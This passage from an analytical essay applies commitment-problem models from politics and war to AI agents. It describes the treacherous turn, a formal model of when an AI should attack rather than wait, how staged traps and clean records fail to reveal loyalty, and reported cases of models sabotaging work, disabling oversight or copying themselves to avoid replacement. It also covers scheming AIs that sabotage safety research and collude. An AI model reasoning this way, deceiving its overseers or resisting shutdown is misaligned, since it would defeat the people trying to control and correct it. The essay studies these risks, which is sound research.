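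A court makes that commitment possible by bringing the captains together. If one of them complains of being cheated, the others stop trusting the leader and refuse to fight. Cheating one captain then has the same consequence as cheating all of them, so the leader prefers to pay. Courtiers can take even the unexplained absence of one of their number as a warning.

The court's power has limits too. With 20 captains on each side, paying everyone is worth only 333 to the leader, so he would do better to keep the full 100 a year until a challenger removes him. A court also fails if the captains are willing to forgive. In a stricter case where leaders and supporters can renegotiate, Myerson finds that leaders cannot recruit anyone without a court that could cause their downfall.

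Guimaraes and Sheedy (2015), in *Guarding the Guardians*, reach a similar conclusion about a ruling group that wants to promise investors it will not seize their property. Once the investment is made, the rulers themselves would gain by breaking the promise. Admitting more people to the ruling group helps protect the promise, because each of them would lose a share of power if the arrangement fell. But new members also take a share of the income, so rulers admit fewer people than would be best for total output. Paying potential rebels to accept the arrangement would not work, because the money would have to come from somebody else, who would then have more reason to rebel.

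The members of a court can enforce a ruler's promise only while he needs their support. If he could replace them all at once, or defend himself without them, he could cheat them without fear.

### Pay that prevents a coup

An army poses the same problem as a governor, except that the ruler also chooses how strong to make it. In *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni (2010) model a rich elite that fears redistribution under democracy. The elite can go without an army and accept democracy, or it can build one and either pay it an efficiency wage or pay it less and risk a coup.

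A government withholds the army's pay if the army attempts a coup. The attempt succeeds with a fixed probability, here written q, and the soldiers then rule permanently. If it fails, the country becomes a democracy and the soldiers return to civilian work. Let a be a soldier's yearly income as a civilian, m the income under military rule, and β the value today of one unit of income next year. An elite that could repress its opponents without fail would prevent a coup by paying each soldier

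w ≥ β[qm + (1 − q)a]

every year. A new democracy that has inherited the army is in a harder position, because everybody expects it to disband the army as soon as it can. It has only one year in which to pay the soldiers, so it must offer

w ≥ βq(m − a)/(1 − β)

all at once. The table applies both conditions to an army whose soldiers would earn 10 as civilians and 30 as rulers, with β at 0.9.

| Chance that a coup succeeds (q) | Yearly wage from a lasting elite | Single payment from a new democracy |
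|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.8 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 90 |
| 0.9 | 25.2 | 162 |

The elite's wage bill rises steadily with q and stays finite even when a coup is certain to succeed, whereas the required bond grows without limit. At q = 0.5, the new democracy has to pay five times what the elite pays, although the soldiers, the prize and the chance of success are the same. If it cannot raise that much in taxes, the soldiers attempt a coup even though the voters would have preferred to buy them off. This is a last-period problem on the enforcer's side, since the soldiers know the payments will stop.

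Acemoglu and colleagues find that a foreign threat can help a democracy avoid a coup, because its promise to keep paying the army is credible when it needs the army for defense. A serious threat also makes power less attractive to plotters, who would have to face the threat themselves. Oil and other natural resources make a coup against a democracy more tempting, because soldiers who seize power also seize the income from them. The effect is ambiguous under a ruling elite, which can use the same income to pay for the army's loyalty.

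Besley and Robinson (2010), in *Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes?* (Latin for "who guards the guards?"), study how strong an army a government should build when it knows the army may later turn on it. If the government can commit to future wages, it can keep a strong army loyal by paying an efficiency wage. Otherwise it has to weigh the danger of a coup against the weakness of a "tin pot" army that could not carry one out.

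A strong army can cost more than it saves, even for a government that keeps its promises. In the table, raising q from 0.1 to 0.5 adds 7.2 to each soldier's yearly wage, or 72 a year for ten soldiers. The stronger army is worth the extra wages only if it prevents more than 72 a year in additional losses to rebels or invaders.

In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the elite builds no army when repression is unlikely to work or inequality is low. It pays for a loyal army when repression works well and it has a lot to lose. In other cases, it builds an army but knowingly underpays it, because it expects to lose less from a possible coup than from paying enough to keep the army loyal.

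### Evidence on pay and coups

Acemoglu and colleagues quote the political scientist Eric Nordlinger, who judged in 1977 that the great majority of coups were at least partly about defending or advancing the army's own interests. Those interests include budgets and influence as well as wages, so his judgment supports the general approach more than any particular wage formula.

It is much harder to establish whether higher spending prevents coups, because governments that fear a coup have the most reason to spend. Suppose calm countries spend 1% of national income on their armies and face a 2% chance of a coup each year. Countries with restless officers would face a 12% chance if they spent the same share, but they spend 4%, which lowers the chance to 6%. The extra spending halves their risk, yet a simple comparison would show coups occurring three times as often in the countries that spend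 more.

High military pay may also be the result of a past coup, since a military government in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues sets taxes to make soldiers' pay as high as possible. They cite a 2004 study by Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin showing that nondemocratic governments spend more on their armies than democracies do. That fits their theory, but the extra money could be buying loyalty, paying for repression or going to soldiers who have already taken power.

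Costa Rica is the usual example of a country that chose instead to abolish its army. It did so in 1949 and remained a democracy, while armies set up dictatorships in Guatemala and El Salvador in the 1950s. But Costa Rica had only one coup between 1891 and 1948. Its army may have been easy to abolish because it had never been powerful, in which case abolition explains less of the later stability than it appears to.

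*Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) lists 457 coup attempts, of which 227 succeeded. That puts q, the probability of success, at about 0.5 for attempted coups. Plotters who expect to fail usually don't try, so this figure overstates the chance that a coup would succeed on an ordinary day.

### Why a ruler may prefer a less able minister

Egorov and Sonin (2011) argue in *Dictators and Their Viziers* that a more competent minister is better at judging when a betrayal would succeed, so a ruler may prefer a less competent one.

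Suppose a ruler's enemies are strong enough to win with the minister's help in 40% of cases. A successful betrayal brings the minister 100, a failed one brings nothing, and he loses his pay either way. A minister who cannot tell strong enemies from weak ones expects 40 from betrayal, so pay of 40 keeps him loyal. If he judges correctly 80% of the time, he will be right in about 73% of the cases in which he thinks the enemy is strong, so the ruler must pay him 73 to keep him loyal in those cases, or 100 if he is always right.

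If the ruler pays all three of them 50, the poor judge never betrays him and the perfect judge betrays him in 40% of cases. To be sure of the perfect judge's loyalty, the ruler has to pay him 60 more than he pays the poor judge, which is worthwhile only if the better minister's other work is worth at least that much more. The ruler could try to keep an able minister from learning how strong the enemy is, but the minister usually needs to know this to do his job.

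## The treacherous turn, or cooperating until strong enough to win

A minister who can tell exactly when a betrayal would succeed will serve loyally until that day. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that a capable AI might do the same, cooperating while it is weak and striking "without warning or provocation" once it is strong enough. He called this change a treacherous turn.

The argument that Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, sets out has five steps:

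1. An AI has a goal that conflicts with what its developers want.
2. If it showed this while weak, the developers would change it or shut it down.
3. It therefore behaves well, and its behavior improves as it gets smarter.
4. The developers conclude that smarter systems are safer, and give it more freedom.
5. Eventually nobody can stop it. Good behavior no longer serves its goal, so it acts on the goal directly.

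The fourth step doesn't require the developers to be foolish. In Bostrom's story, smarter driverless cars do crash less, and smarter military robots do cause less collateral damage. This trend holds until the AI is strong enough that its intelligence makes it dangerous.

*Treacherous Turn*, an Alignment Forum entry, identifies two abilities that matter here: taking what one wants by force and resisting shutdown. An agent with only the first could steal the money in an account, but its operators could still shut it down and recover the money.

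An AI can also turn without having planned to. *Scheming AIs* (2023) points out that Bostrom's definition does not require the early good behavior to be a pretense. Bostrom's example is an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first, the only way to do this is to give helpful answers and earn money. Later the AI works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would make the sponsor happier. Its goal never changes, and its early helpfulness is sincere.

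In the extreme case, the AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, a position so strong that no other party can stop or punish it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a similar definition for states, as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. No bond can deter an agent in that position, because no enforcer could collect it. But an agent can escape a bond with much less power, because it only has to defeat whoever collects that bond.

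### A last round that the agent chooses

In the ten-round example, both sides knew that round 10 was the last, so the client could protect itself by holding the bond through round 10. In a treacherous turn, the agent picks the last round, after its chance of success, q, rises above q*, the highest chance at which the bond still deters. The enforcer may not know that q has passed q*, since the agent may understand its own abilities better than anyone else.

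Uncertainty about the end helped sustain cooperation in the earlier example because the agent knew no more than the client about when it would come. It doesn't help if only the enforcer is uncertain.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) illustrates the treacherous turn with Shakespeare's *King Lear*. Lear divided his kingdom according to how much each daughter said she loved him, and the two who flattered him kept up the act only while it served them. Once he had handed over the kingdom, he could not take it back.

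### What a clean record shows

Suppose an enforcer thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent is waiting for a chance to defect and a 90% chance that it is loyal. As long as q is below q*, both kinds of agent behave well. Because good behavior is equally likely from either, a million clean trials leave the estimate at 10%.

A real agent might give itself away while it waits. If it does so in one trial in 1,000 on average, it gets through 1,000 trials undetected with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A clean record over 1,000 trials therefore multiplies the odds that the agent is waiting by 0.37, which lowers the enforcer's estimate of that probability from 10% to about 4%. Cutting the odds to a hundredth of their original value would take about 4,600 clean trials.

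If a treacherous agent slips only once in 100,000 chances, 1,000 clean trials reduce the estimated probability that the agent is treacherous from 10% to 9.9%. The enforcer doesn't know the actual slip rate, which probably falls as agents become more capable.

A bond makes good behavior even weaker evidence of loyalty. In the earlier example with a prize of 100, a waiting agent without a bond would attack at any q above 0.05, so doing nothing when it had a 30% chance of success would be good evidence of loyalty. With a bond of 500, the threshold q* rises to 0.84. A waiting agent would then also do nothing at 30%, so its inaction doesn't show what it would do without the bond.

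The enforcer could stage false opportunities to see whether the agent takes them. This works on an agent that doesn't suspect a trap. But an agent that thinks half of these opportunities are traps will treat an apparent 90% chance of success as 45%. With a bond of 500, it then refuses every opportunity, real or staged. The traps deter the agent, but its refusals don't show whether it is loyal.

### Would weaker systems give the game away?

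One objection is that less capable AIs would misjudge their chances, attempt a treacherous turn too early and fail in public, which would warn everybody. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that current systems already show the building blocks of a treacherous turn, such as deception and strategic planning.

An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon also has a reason to defect at poor odds, since it will have no later chance. Bostrom replies that such an AI might not mind being replaced if it expects its successor to have a similar goal. It might even break down in some reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine it put more trust in the next version.

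Early failures are useful only if people learn the right lesson from them. In Bostrom's story, people respond to accidents by calling for smarter systems. Developers who train away each visible failure may also be left with the agents that are best at waiting to defect until they are strong enough to win.

Large bonds make failed attempts, which serve as early warnings, rarer. An agent without a bond that acts as soon as its chance of success, q, passes 0.05 fails in about 19 of 20 attempts. With a bond of 500, it waits until q passes 0.84 and fails about one time in six. The larger bond is still useful because it prevents every attack at lower odds, but an enforcer that relies on one should expect little warning.

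### Would power grow too slowly, or among too many rivals?

A second objection is that no single AI will pull far enough ahead. Patell and Guest say it is "not at all clear" that even a state with sole possession of powerful AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage. The state would have to reduce the harm it expected from retaliation to a tolerable level, which would be hard against nuclear powers.

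In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) give reasons to expect faster change. They imagine an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if these copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year.

They also describe how people could lose control slowly. Companies and armies would hand one decision after another to AI systems because their competitors did the same, until switching the systems off would do too much damage. An enforcer in that position could still take the bond in principle but would not dare to, much as West Virginia's regulator left ERP's bonds uncollected.

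Gradual growth helps the enforcer by giving it more time to notice the change and ask for a larger bond. But q can still cross q*, and as q approaches 1, the required bond soon exceeds anything the agent could post.

Rivals help if they would expose an attack or resist it. They help less if they are copies of the same model, which may all defect together. The objection is much stronger against a world takeover than against an attack that only has to defeat one court or vault.

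### Does training produce agents that wait?

The third objection is that waiting for years requires a long-range goal, and training may not produce one. *Scheming AIs* describes an AI that wants only a high reward for its current episode, a self-contained stretch of training. Such an AI would have no reason to wait for an opportunity next year, so it might be easy to catch. It might also be hard to deter, because it wouldn't care about losing a bond that its enforcer would return after the episode.

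Experimental evidence is limited. TrojAI, a US research program on malicious behavior hidden in AI models, tried to produce something like a treacherous turn in simple simulated environments. A signal or a second agent stood in for the human observer, and the rewards favored a turn. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), no turn emerged from ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. But the team could easily build one in by tampering with the training data or training the agent to imitate an example.

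The negative result is some evidence that agents don't readily learn a treacherous turn on their own, since these agents had an incentive to turn and did not discover the strategy. But simple environments are a poor guide to models that can read about the strategy and reason about it in words. The positive result shows that someone can build this behavior into an agent, so an enforcer also has to consider who trained the agent.

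### Why the enforcer may act first

An enforcer that expects the agent to become stronger than it has a reason to act while it can still win. The agent would like to promise restraint, but it could break that promise once it was strong. Political scientists have studied this problem as a cause of war.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) describes two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other. Repeated dealings cannot help them, because the victim of the first betrayal would be dead and unable to retaliate.

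A shift in power creates a similar problem even between sides that understand each other perfectly. The following example uses the general model from *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006). Two states share an income of 100 a year, and each year's delay reduces the value of a payment by 5%, so the whole stream is worth 2,000 today. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of the income, and the winner would get the rest. The declining state has an 80% chance of winning a war fought this year, but only a 30% chance from next year on.

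| What happens | Value to the declining state | Value to the rising state |
|---|---|---|
| War this year | 1,280 | 320 |
| Peace, with the best terms the rising state can credibly offer | 936 | 1,064 |
| Peace, with a permanent split of 65 to 35 | 1,300 | 700 |

Both states prefer the permanent split to war. But from next year the rising state could expect the equivalent of 56 a year from fighting, so it would no longer accept 35. The most it can credibly offer is the full 100 this year and 44 a year afterwards. That is worth only 936 to the declining state, which therefore attacks.

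Powell's condition for this kind of breakdown is that the increase in what the rising state could secure by force is larger than the amount that peace would save. Here, what the state could secure rises from 320 to 1,064 in today's value. That increase of 744 is larger than the 400 that peace would save, so war follows.

The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the declining state's chance of winning fell evenly from 80% to 30% over ten years, and it received the whole income in the meantime, peace would be worth about 1,329 to it, so it would prefer not to fight. Gradual growth in AI power would help for the same reason.

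Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not fear an invasion. German leaders in 1914 had this worry about Russia's growing army, although Fearon thinks it only made them more willing to risk a war that also had other causes.

An enforcer facing an AI agent can act first by switching the agent off. Suppose the enforcer still thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent is waiting to defect, it would lose 1,000 from a treacherous turn, and a loyal agent's future work is worth 50. Keeping the agent risks an expected loss of 100 for an expected benefit of 45, so the enforcer shuts it down, even though there is a 90% chance that the agent is loyal.

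An agent that expects to be shut down has less reason to wait. It would lose what it would gain from continuing to cooperate, and a deleted agent can't spend a returned bond, so it may have nothing to lose by attacking at poor odds. Each side's fear then gives the other a reason to act sooner.

Fearon's remedy is for the rising side to limit or give away the sources of its new strength. With an AI agent, the enforcer can impose the limit, for example by denying the agent access to the systems that hold the bond. This keeps q low without relying on the agent's promise.

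### Can a rising power post a bond?

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could reassure rivals who fear that it will gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI. They argue that spending money to show good intentions fails because an aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from avoiding an early attack. If a restrained state would pay 10 to avoid the attack and an aggressive one would pay 100, the aggressive state can imitate any gesture that the restrained one can afford.

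A bond is more promising, because a state loses it only by breaking its word. Patell and Guest suggest placing assets with a third party, and they see three difficulties:

- **When to return the assets.** An aggressive state could wait until it had them back and attack the next day. One answer is to keep AI chips permanently in a country that could seize or destroy them, while the owner uses them remotely.
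- **How much to deposit.** A sum that looks huge now may be trivial to a country that powerful AI has made far richer.
- **Whether the state could take the assets back by force.** The holder could destroy them at the first sign of an attack, so the attacker would have to strike the rival and the holder at the same moment.

They think the United States is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today. But they add that complete reassurance may not be necessary, because rivals cannot be sure that such an advantage is possible or that America is about to gain it. In the two-state example, the declining state prefers peace if it thinks the chance of the shift is below about 55%.

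### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues propose relying on the threat of early action rather than trying to remove it. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would sabotage any rival project that threatened to produce a dominant AI or one beyond human control. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side could attack without being destroyed itself.

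The AI project is like a bond that a rival can destroy, and the rival must act before the project makes its owner too strong. Hendrycks and colleagues describe escalating responses, from spying and covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data, to open cyberattacks on power and cooling, and then to missile strikes on datacenters and wider hostilities.

They claim that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, because sabotage is much easier than defense. An underground datacenter could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and push total spending into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders or hackers could still damage it. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend that states agree on what each rung of the ladder means, build datacenters far from cities and allow inspections.

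The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favors halting the development of superhuman AI, doubts that the threat of sabotage would work. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) first questions whether a rival could tell when to act. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as a red line, but automation advances in small steps, none of which clearly crosses it. If the final stage went quickly, a rival might notice too late. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that states can use the threat to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, since the threat is credible only if the state making it can already see what the other state is doing.

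MIRI's other main objection is that sabotage only delays a project. Developers can restore an earlier saved version of a model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear program, probably hit only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games on AI competition, sabotage slowed both sides but stopped neither.

Suppose a project has a 30% chance of getting past its saboteurs, success is worth 100, and abandoning the project brings no other benefit. By the bond formula, the developer must then lose at least 43 from each failed attempt to be deterred (0.3 × 100 / 0.7). If sabotage destroys only a training run worth 5, each attempt is worth 26.5 on average, and the developer should keep trying. Saboteurs can deter the developer by succeeding more often or by doing more damage. MIRI expects that they would have to threaten assets unrelated to AI, which is more likely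 to lead to war.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also opposes a race to build human-level AI and raises the same concern about escalation. If developers learned to protect their projects from hackers and other saboteurs, only missile attacks would still threaten them, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. Owners have good reasons to want better security, but it would remove the milder ways to collect on the bond.

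*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to states racing toward superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war. Patell and Guest cite other researchers who think preventive conflict is much less likely. The disagreement is partly about how suddenly power would shift and how confident rivals would be that the shift was imminent.

MIRI would draw the red line much earlier, at manufacturing advanced chips or concentrating large numbers of them in datacenters. Rivals could monitor these activities more easily and would have time to respond before the owner became too strong to stop. But states would also give up, or at least postpone, much of the benefit of advanced AI.

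## Modelling the point at which an AI agent stops cooperating

Once an agent's chance of success, q, has passed q*, it gains more on average from attacking the enforcer than from cooperating forever. But if q is still rising, the agent may do better to cooperate a little longer before attacking, provided its developers don't replace it in the meantime.

### Attacking now or later

Let h be the chance in any period that the developers replace the agent or change its goals before it acts. Suppose the agent earns little while it waits and ends up with nothing if they replace it. An attack next period can succeed only if the agent is still there to make it, so the agent waits as long as

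(1 − h) × (next period's q) > today's q.

The table applies this rule to an agent with q = 0.5 today and h = 10%.

| Growth of q per period | Next period's q | Chance of lasting until then and winning | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.54 | Wait |
| 8% | 0.54 | 0.486 | Attack now |

The size of the prize does not affect the agent's choice, because the agent would win the same prize either way. The threshold is a growth rate of h/(1 − h), or about 11% here.

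Since q cannot exceed 1, its growth must eventually slow. With h at 10%, an agent attacks once its q has passed 0.9, because even certain success next period would be worth less than attacking now.

Suppose q starts at 0.4 and grows by 20% a period. The agent waits five periods, until q is almost 1. It has a 59% chance of lasting that long, so the overall chance of a successful attack is also about 59%. If the developers double h to 20%, the agent attacks immediately, which makes an attack certain but lowers the chance of a successful one to 40%. Developers can avoid this trade-off by replacing the agent without warning while q is still below q*.

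News about the future can also trigger an attack. An agent that is waiting because its q grows by 20% a period will attack if it learns that growth is about to fall to 8%. Freezing an agent's access to new systems is therefore safest before q reaches q*. An expected jump in q can make the agent wait instead. If q will grow by 8% this period and 40% in the next, waiting two periods multiplies the agent's chance of winning by 0.81 × 1.08 × 1.4, or about 1.22, so it waits even though looking only one period ahead favors attacking.

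Replacement matters less to an agent if its successor will pursue the same goal. If half of all possible successors would, only half of the 10% risk counts as a loss. The dividing line then falls to about 5%, so the agent whose q grows by 8% waits too.

The developers could also promise to pay the agent when they replace it. With a prize of 100, no bond, and q at 0.5 and growing 8% per period, attacking now is worth 50 on average and waiting is worth 48.6. A promised payment of 14 makes the two equal, because the agent has a 10% chance of collecting it next period. But the payment has to rise with q. Once q reaches 1 and stops growing, the payment must equal the whole prize to keep the agent waiting.

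### What the agent wants

So far the agent has valued every unit of resources equally. If it doesn't, q* becomes the value it places on V + B divided by the value it places on W + B. The table uses the earlier example, with a prize of 100 and a continuation value of 5.

| What the agent values | q* with no bond | q* with a bond of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit equally | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| The square root of the amount it has | 0.22 | 0.61 |
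| Only the first 10 units | 0.5 | 1 |
| Only a project that costs 50 units | 0 | 1 |

The second and third agents have diminishing returns, so a huge prize is worth less to them and they need a better chance of winning before they will risk what they already have. The fourth agent shows that wanting only a limited amount does not always make an agent safe. Five units are useless to it, so without a bond it has nothing to lose and will attack at any odds. With 55 units, it can complete its project honestly and has no reason to attack.

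An agent with diminishing returns also dislikes gambling with resources. This aversion raises q*, but it does not change the choice between attacking now and later, since both are gambles for the same prize. It also makes a sure payment more attractive, so the promised payment on replacement falls from 14 to about 2 for the agent that values the square root of its resources.

Some agents might instead be cautious because they doubt their own estimate of q. An agent that thinks q lies between 0.6 and 1, and plans for the worst case, behaves as if q were 0.6. With a bond of 50 and square-root preferences, a q of 0.6 is just low enough to deter it.

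Promising an AI a small amount of resources can do a lot to deter an attack if the AI has mixed preferences. Suppose a tiny amount of resources satisfies half of what the AI cares about, and it gets that amount if it cooperates but loses it if it attacks and fails. The other half grows in proportion to its share of all resources. Such an AI attacks only if q, the probability that the attack succeeds, is above 0.5. Promising it 1% of all resources raises the threshold to 0.505.

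For an AI with only the second kind of preference, the same promise raises the threshold from 0 to 0.01. If every value of q is equally likely, the promise deters more attacks by this AI than by the AI with mixed preferences, but those attacks would almost always have failed. The promise therefore prevents about 50 times as many successful takeovers by the AI with mixed preferences.

### Rivalry among AIs

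A rival with different goals gives an agent reason to attack sooner. If there is a 10% chance each period that the rival takes over first, on top of the 10% chance that the agent is replaced, an agent that waits one period has a 0.81 chance of still being able to attack. Even if q grows by 20% in that period, waiting multiplies the agent's chance of winning by 0.97, so it attacks now.

Rivals can also reduce the prize. If the agent would have to give up half of its winnings, W falls from 100 to 50 and, with a bond of 50, q* rises from 0.37 to 0.55. Rivalry therefore makes agents less willing to attack, but quicker to attack once it is worthwhile.

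Humans have a chance to recruit informers when the AIs in a plot have different goals. Suppose twenty such AIs could take over together with a 40% chance of success, after which each would be equally likely to end up in control. Each AI expects to gain 2% of the total. Humans could offer 3% to the first one that exposes the plot. Every member would rather accept than continue, and each also has to worry that another will talk first. If the twenty AIs are copies that share a goal, however, each cares only whether some copy wins. The plot is then worth 40% to each of them, so none would accept 3%.

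The number of independent AIs also affects how useful a payment is. If three AIs each have a 20% chance of coming forward unprompted, there is a 49% chance that at least one will. Payments that raise each AI's chance to 35% raise the chance that at least one comes forward to 73%. With ten AIs that each have a 50% chance of coming forward, humans are almost certain to hear from one even without payment, so payment adds very little.

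### A game between humans and AIs

In the timing model, humans decide only how often to replace the agent. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) instead treat humans and AIs as two players who can attack each other. They argue that giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage could make both sides prefer peace.

They divide AIs that have goals of their own into three tiers:

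- Humans can reliably control a low-power system, whatever it wants. Salib and Goldstein put the systems available when they wrote in this group, because humans could simply turn them off.
- A moderate-power system has some chance of escaping human control but could also lose a fight. This tier covers a wide range of abilities around the human level.
- A high-power system could reliably overpower humanity and might need nothing from it.

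They expect law to make a difference mainly in the middle tier. In the bond model's terms, q is close to 0 for a low-power system and close to 1 for a high-power one.

Their game begins with AIs as the property of the companies that built them. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone. Humans attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it, and the AI attacks by doing anything that permanently stops humans from interfering.

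| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. The exact figures are arbitrary, but their order matters. It reflects the assumptions that fighting destroys resources, the winner takes what is left, and striking is better than waiting to be struck.

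There is some evidence that AIs resist replacement. Salib and Goldstein cite two studies in which researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. Some of the models responded by introducing subtle mistakes into their work, trying to disable oversight, or trying to copy themselves to another server.

Legal penalties would not change the AI's choice in this game, because it already expects humans to shut it down. A contract not to attack each other would fail too. Salib and Goldstein write that after a successful attack "there would be no functioning courts left in which to sue".

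They also consider giving AIs a right not to be deleted while letting companies make them work. In their example, the AI gets 1,500 from obeying and humans get 3,500, so both prefer this arrangement to war. But this result depends heavily on the numbers. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone. If a one-sided attack were worth only 3,999 to the winner, there would not be enough to satisfy both.

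### How repeated trade changes the game

Trade adds to the total instead of dividing a fixed amount. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and an ordinary court could enforce the deal because neither side's survival is at stake. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each side gains 3 from a completed deal, so after 1,667 deals each has earned 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

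The right to trade raises V, the value of continued cooperation, so it deters defection just as strongly when q is high. Rights also give the AI something to lose. Once it owns property, a court can fine it, and it can post its own bond.

The calculation leaves out the chance that the trade will stop. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that discounting future gains would generally just mean more deals were needed. That holds only if the discount is tiny. If there is a 1% chance after each deal that no more will follow, all future trade is worth 3/0.01, or 300, however long it might continue. Future trade is worth more than 5,000 only if the chance of stopping is below 0.06% per deal.

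The volume of trade therefore matters more than the number of deals. Suppose the AI faces a 10% chance each year that its developers will replace it. Trade must then bring in at least 500 a year to be worth 5,000, which takes about 167 deals a year. An AI that does thousands of jobs a year could easily reach that level, but one that expects its developers to replace it within a month probably could not.

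Even when trade is valuable enough, each side has to trust the other. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because a player that trades while the other attacks gets nothing. Let T be the total value of trade to each side and p the chance that the other side will trade. Trading is the better choice if

p > 1,000 / (T − 4,000).

At 1,667 deals, each side has to be 99.9% sure that the other will cooperate. At 2,000 deals, when T is 6,000, 50% is enough, and at about 3,300 deals, 17% is enough. Salib and Goldstein think law could supply some of this trust, since granting rights would publicly signal that humans intend to trade.

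Their model also barely allows for a treacherous turn. An attacker ends up with 5,000 in total whether it attacks at the start or after 1,000 deals. In reality, an AI could keep the 3,000 it had earned by then, use some of it to improve its chances, and seize what humans had earned. It would then compare what it could gain by attacking only with what it could gain from future trade.

Salib and Goldstein recognize that wealth could make AIs dangerous. They would let an AI keep its rights only if it did not use its resources to become better at harming people. They would also deny AIs the right to improve themselves, to copy themselves without oversight and to keep their activities private. In the timing model, self-improvement and unsupervised copying would make q grow faster, and privacy would make its growth harder to see.

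Trade protects people only as long as they have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they could still have something to sell even if AIs became better than humans at every job. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour still saves money by paying an accountant $300. Similarly, an AI that is short of computer chips might pay humans to maintain its servers, because human workers don't use up chips.

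The argument fails if humans also need the scarce resource. An AI short of energy would rather do the work itself, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that it would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply. The last-round problem would also return if both sides could foresee the date when human labor would lose its value, because the result requires that the trade have no fixed end.

Some evidence for a link between trade and peace comes from studies of people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomized trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But the main worry about AI is that it might rapidly become stronger or less dependent on humans, and neither side was changing in that way in these cases.

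### Paying AIs that are too weak to win

Property rights for AIs would need new laws, but a developer could offer a particular AI a payment much sooner. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* recommends starting with AIs that are unlikely to gain control. A schemer here is an AI that hides goals its developers would not want and acts strategically to advance them. An early schemer has at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future and expects more capable successors to replace it.

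The proposal describes a fictional AI called CoCo-Q, which helps a company with its research in March 2028. It would like to seize power but knows it would fail, so it mostly does its job and occasionally sabotages safety research. In December the company deploys a successor, CoCo-R, which eventually leads to an AI takeover. CoCo-Q gains nothing from its caution, because the successor has different goals. Both CoCo-Q and the humans would have done better if CoCo-Q had revealed what it knew.

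Redwood Research suggests offering such an AI a donation to a foundation that would represent its interests. In return, the AI could demonstrate its misalignment, stop its sabotage, report security holes or reveal the signals that AIs use to collude. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. The AI could then spend it on anything harmless. The foundation's trustees could sign contracts for the AI, which has no legal standing to sign them itself.

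A numerical example shows why both sides might accept a deal. Suppose an early AI has a 0.5% chance of taking over, while a later AI has a 40% chance of taking over and a 2% chance of sharing the early AI's goals. If the early AI refuses to help, it can expect 0.5% + 0.8%, or 1.3% of all future resources. Suppose its help would cut the later AI's chance of winning to 30%. The early AI would still expect 0.6% from the chance that the later AI wins and shares its goals, so the payment must be worth at least 0.7%.

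Humans stay in control 70% of the time in this example, so a promise of 1% is enough if the early AI fully trusts it. If the AI thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that humans will keep their promise, humans must promise 4%. Even if they hand over the full 4%, their expected share rises from 59.5% to 67.2%.

The later AI might try to outbid the humans by rewarding an early AI that had helped it. Redwood Research thinks humans have the advantage because they already exist and can negotiate openly. The early AI might also try to train its successor to share its goals, but it would have to do so secretly, and its own developers had failed to give it their goals despite being in a much stronger position.

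Humans must offer far more to an AI that is already strong. Suppose they sincerely offer it half of all future resources. If there is a 50% chance that they will hand those resources over, the offer is worth 25% of the total. If the AI halves that value because it cannot be sure the evidence is real, the offer is worth 12.5%. That might outweigh a 10% chance of a successful takeover, but not a 15% chance. On these figures, humans give up an average of 25% of future resources to avoid a 10% risk of losing all of them.

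Threats are a poor substitute for payments, even though they look cheaper. An AI that expects its developers to delete it has little more to lose, so an effective threat would have to involve something worse than deletion. Carrying it out could mean deliberately harming a system that may be able to suffer. Threats would also undermine the trust that offers of payment depend on. A bond differs from a threat because the AI accepts it in advance.

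### Why an AI might not believe the offer

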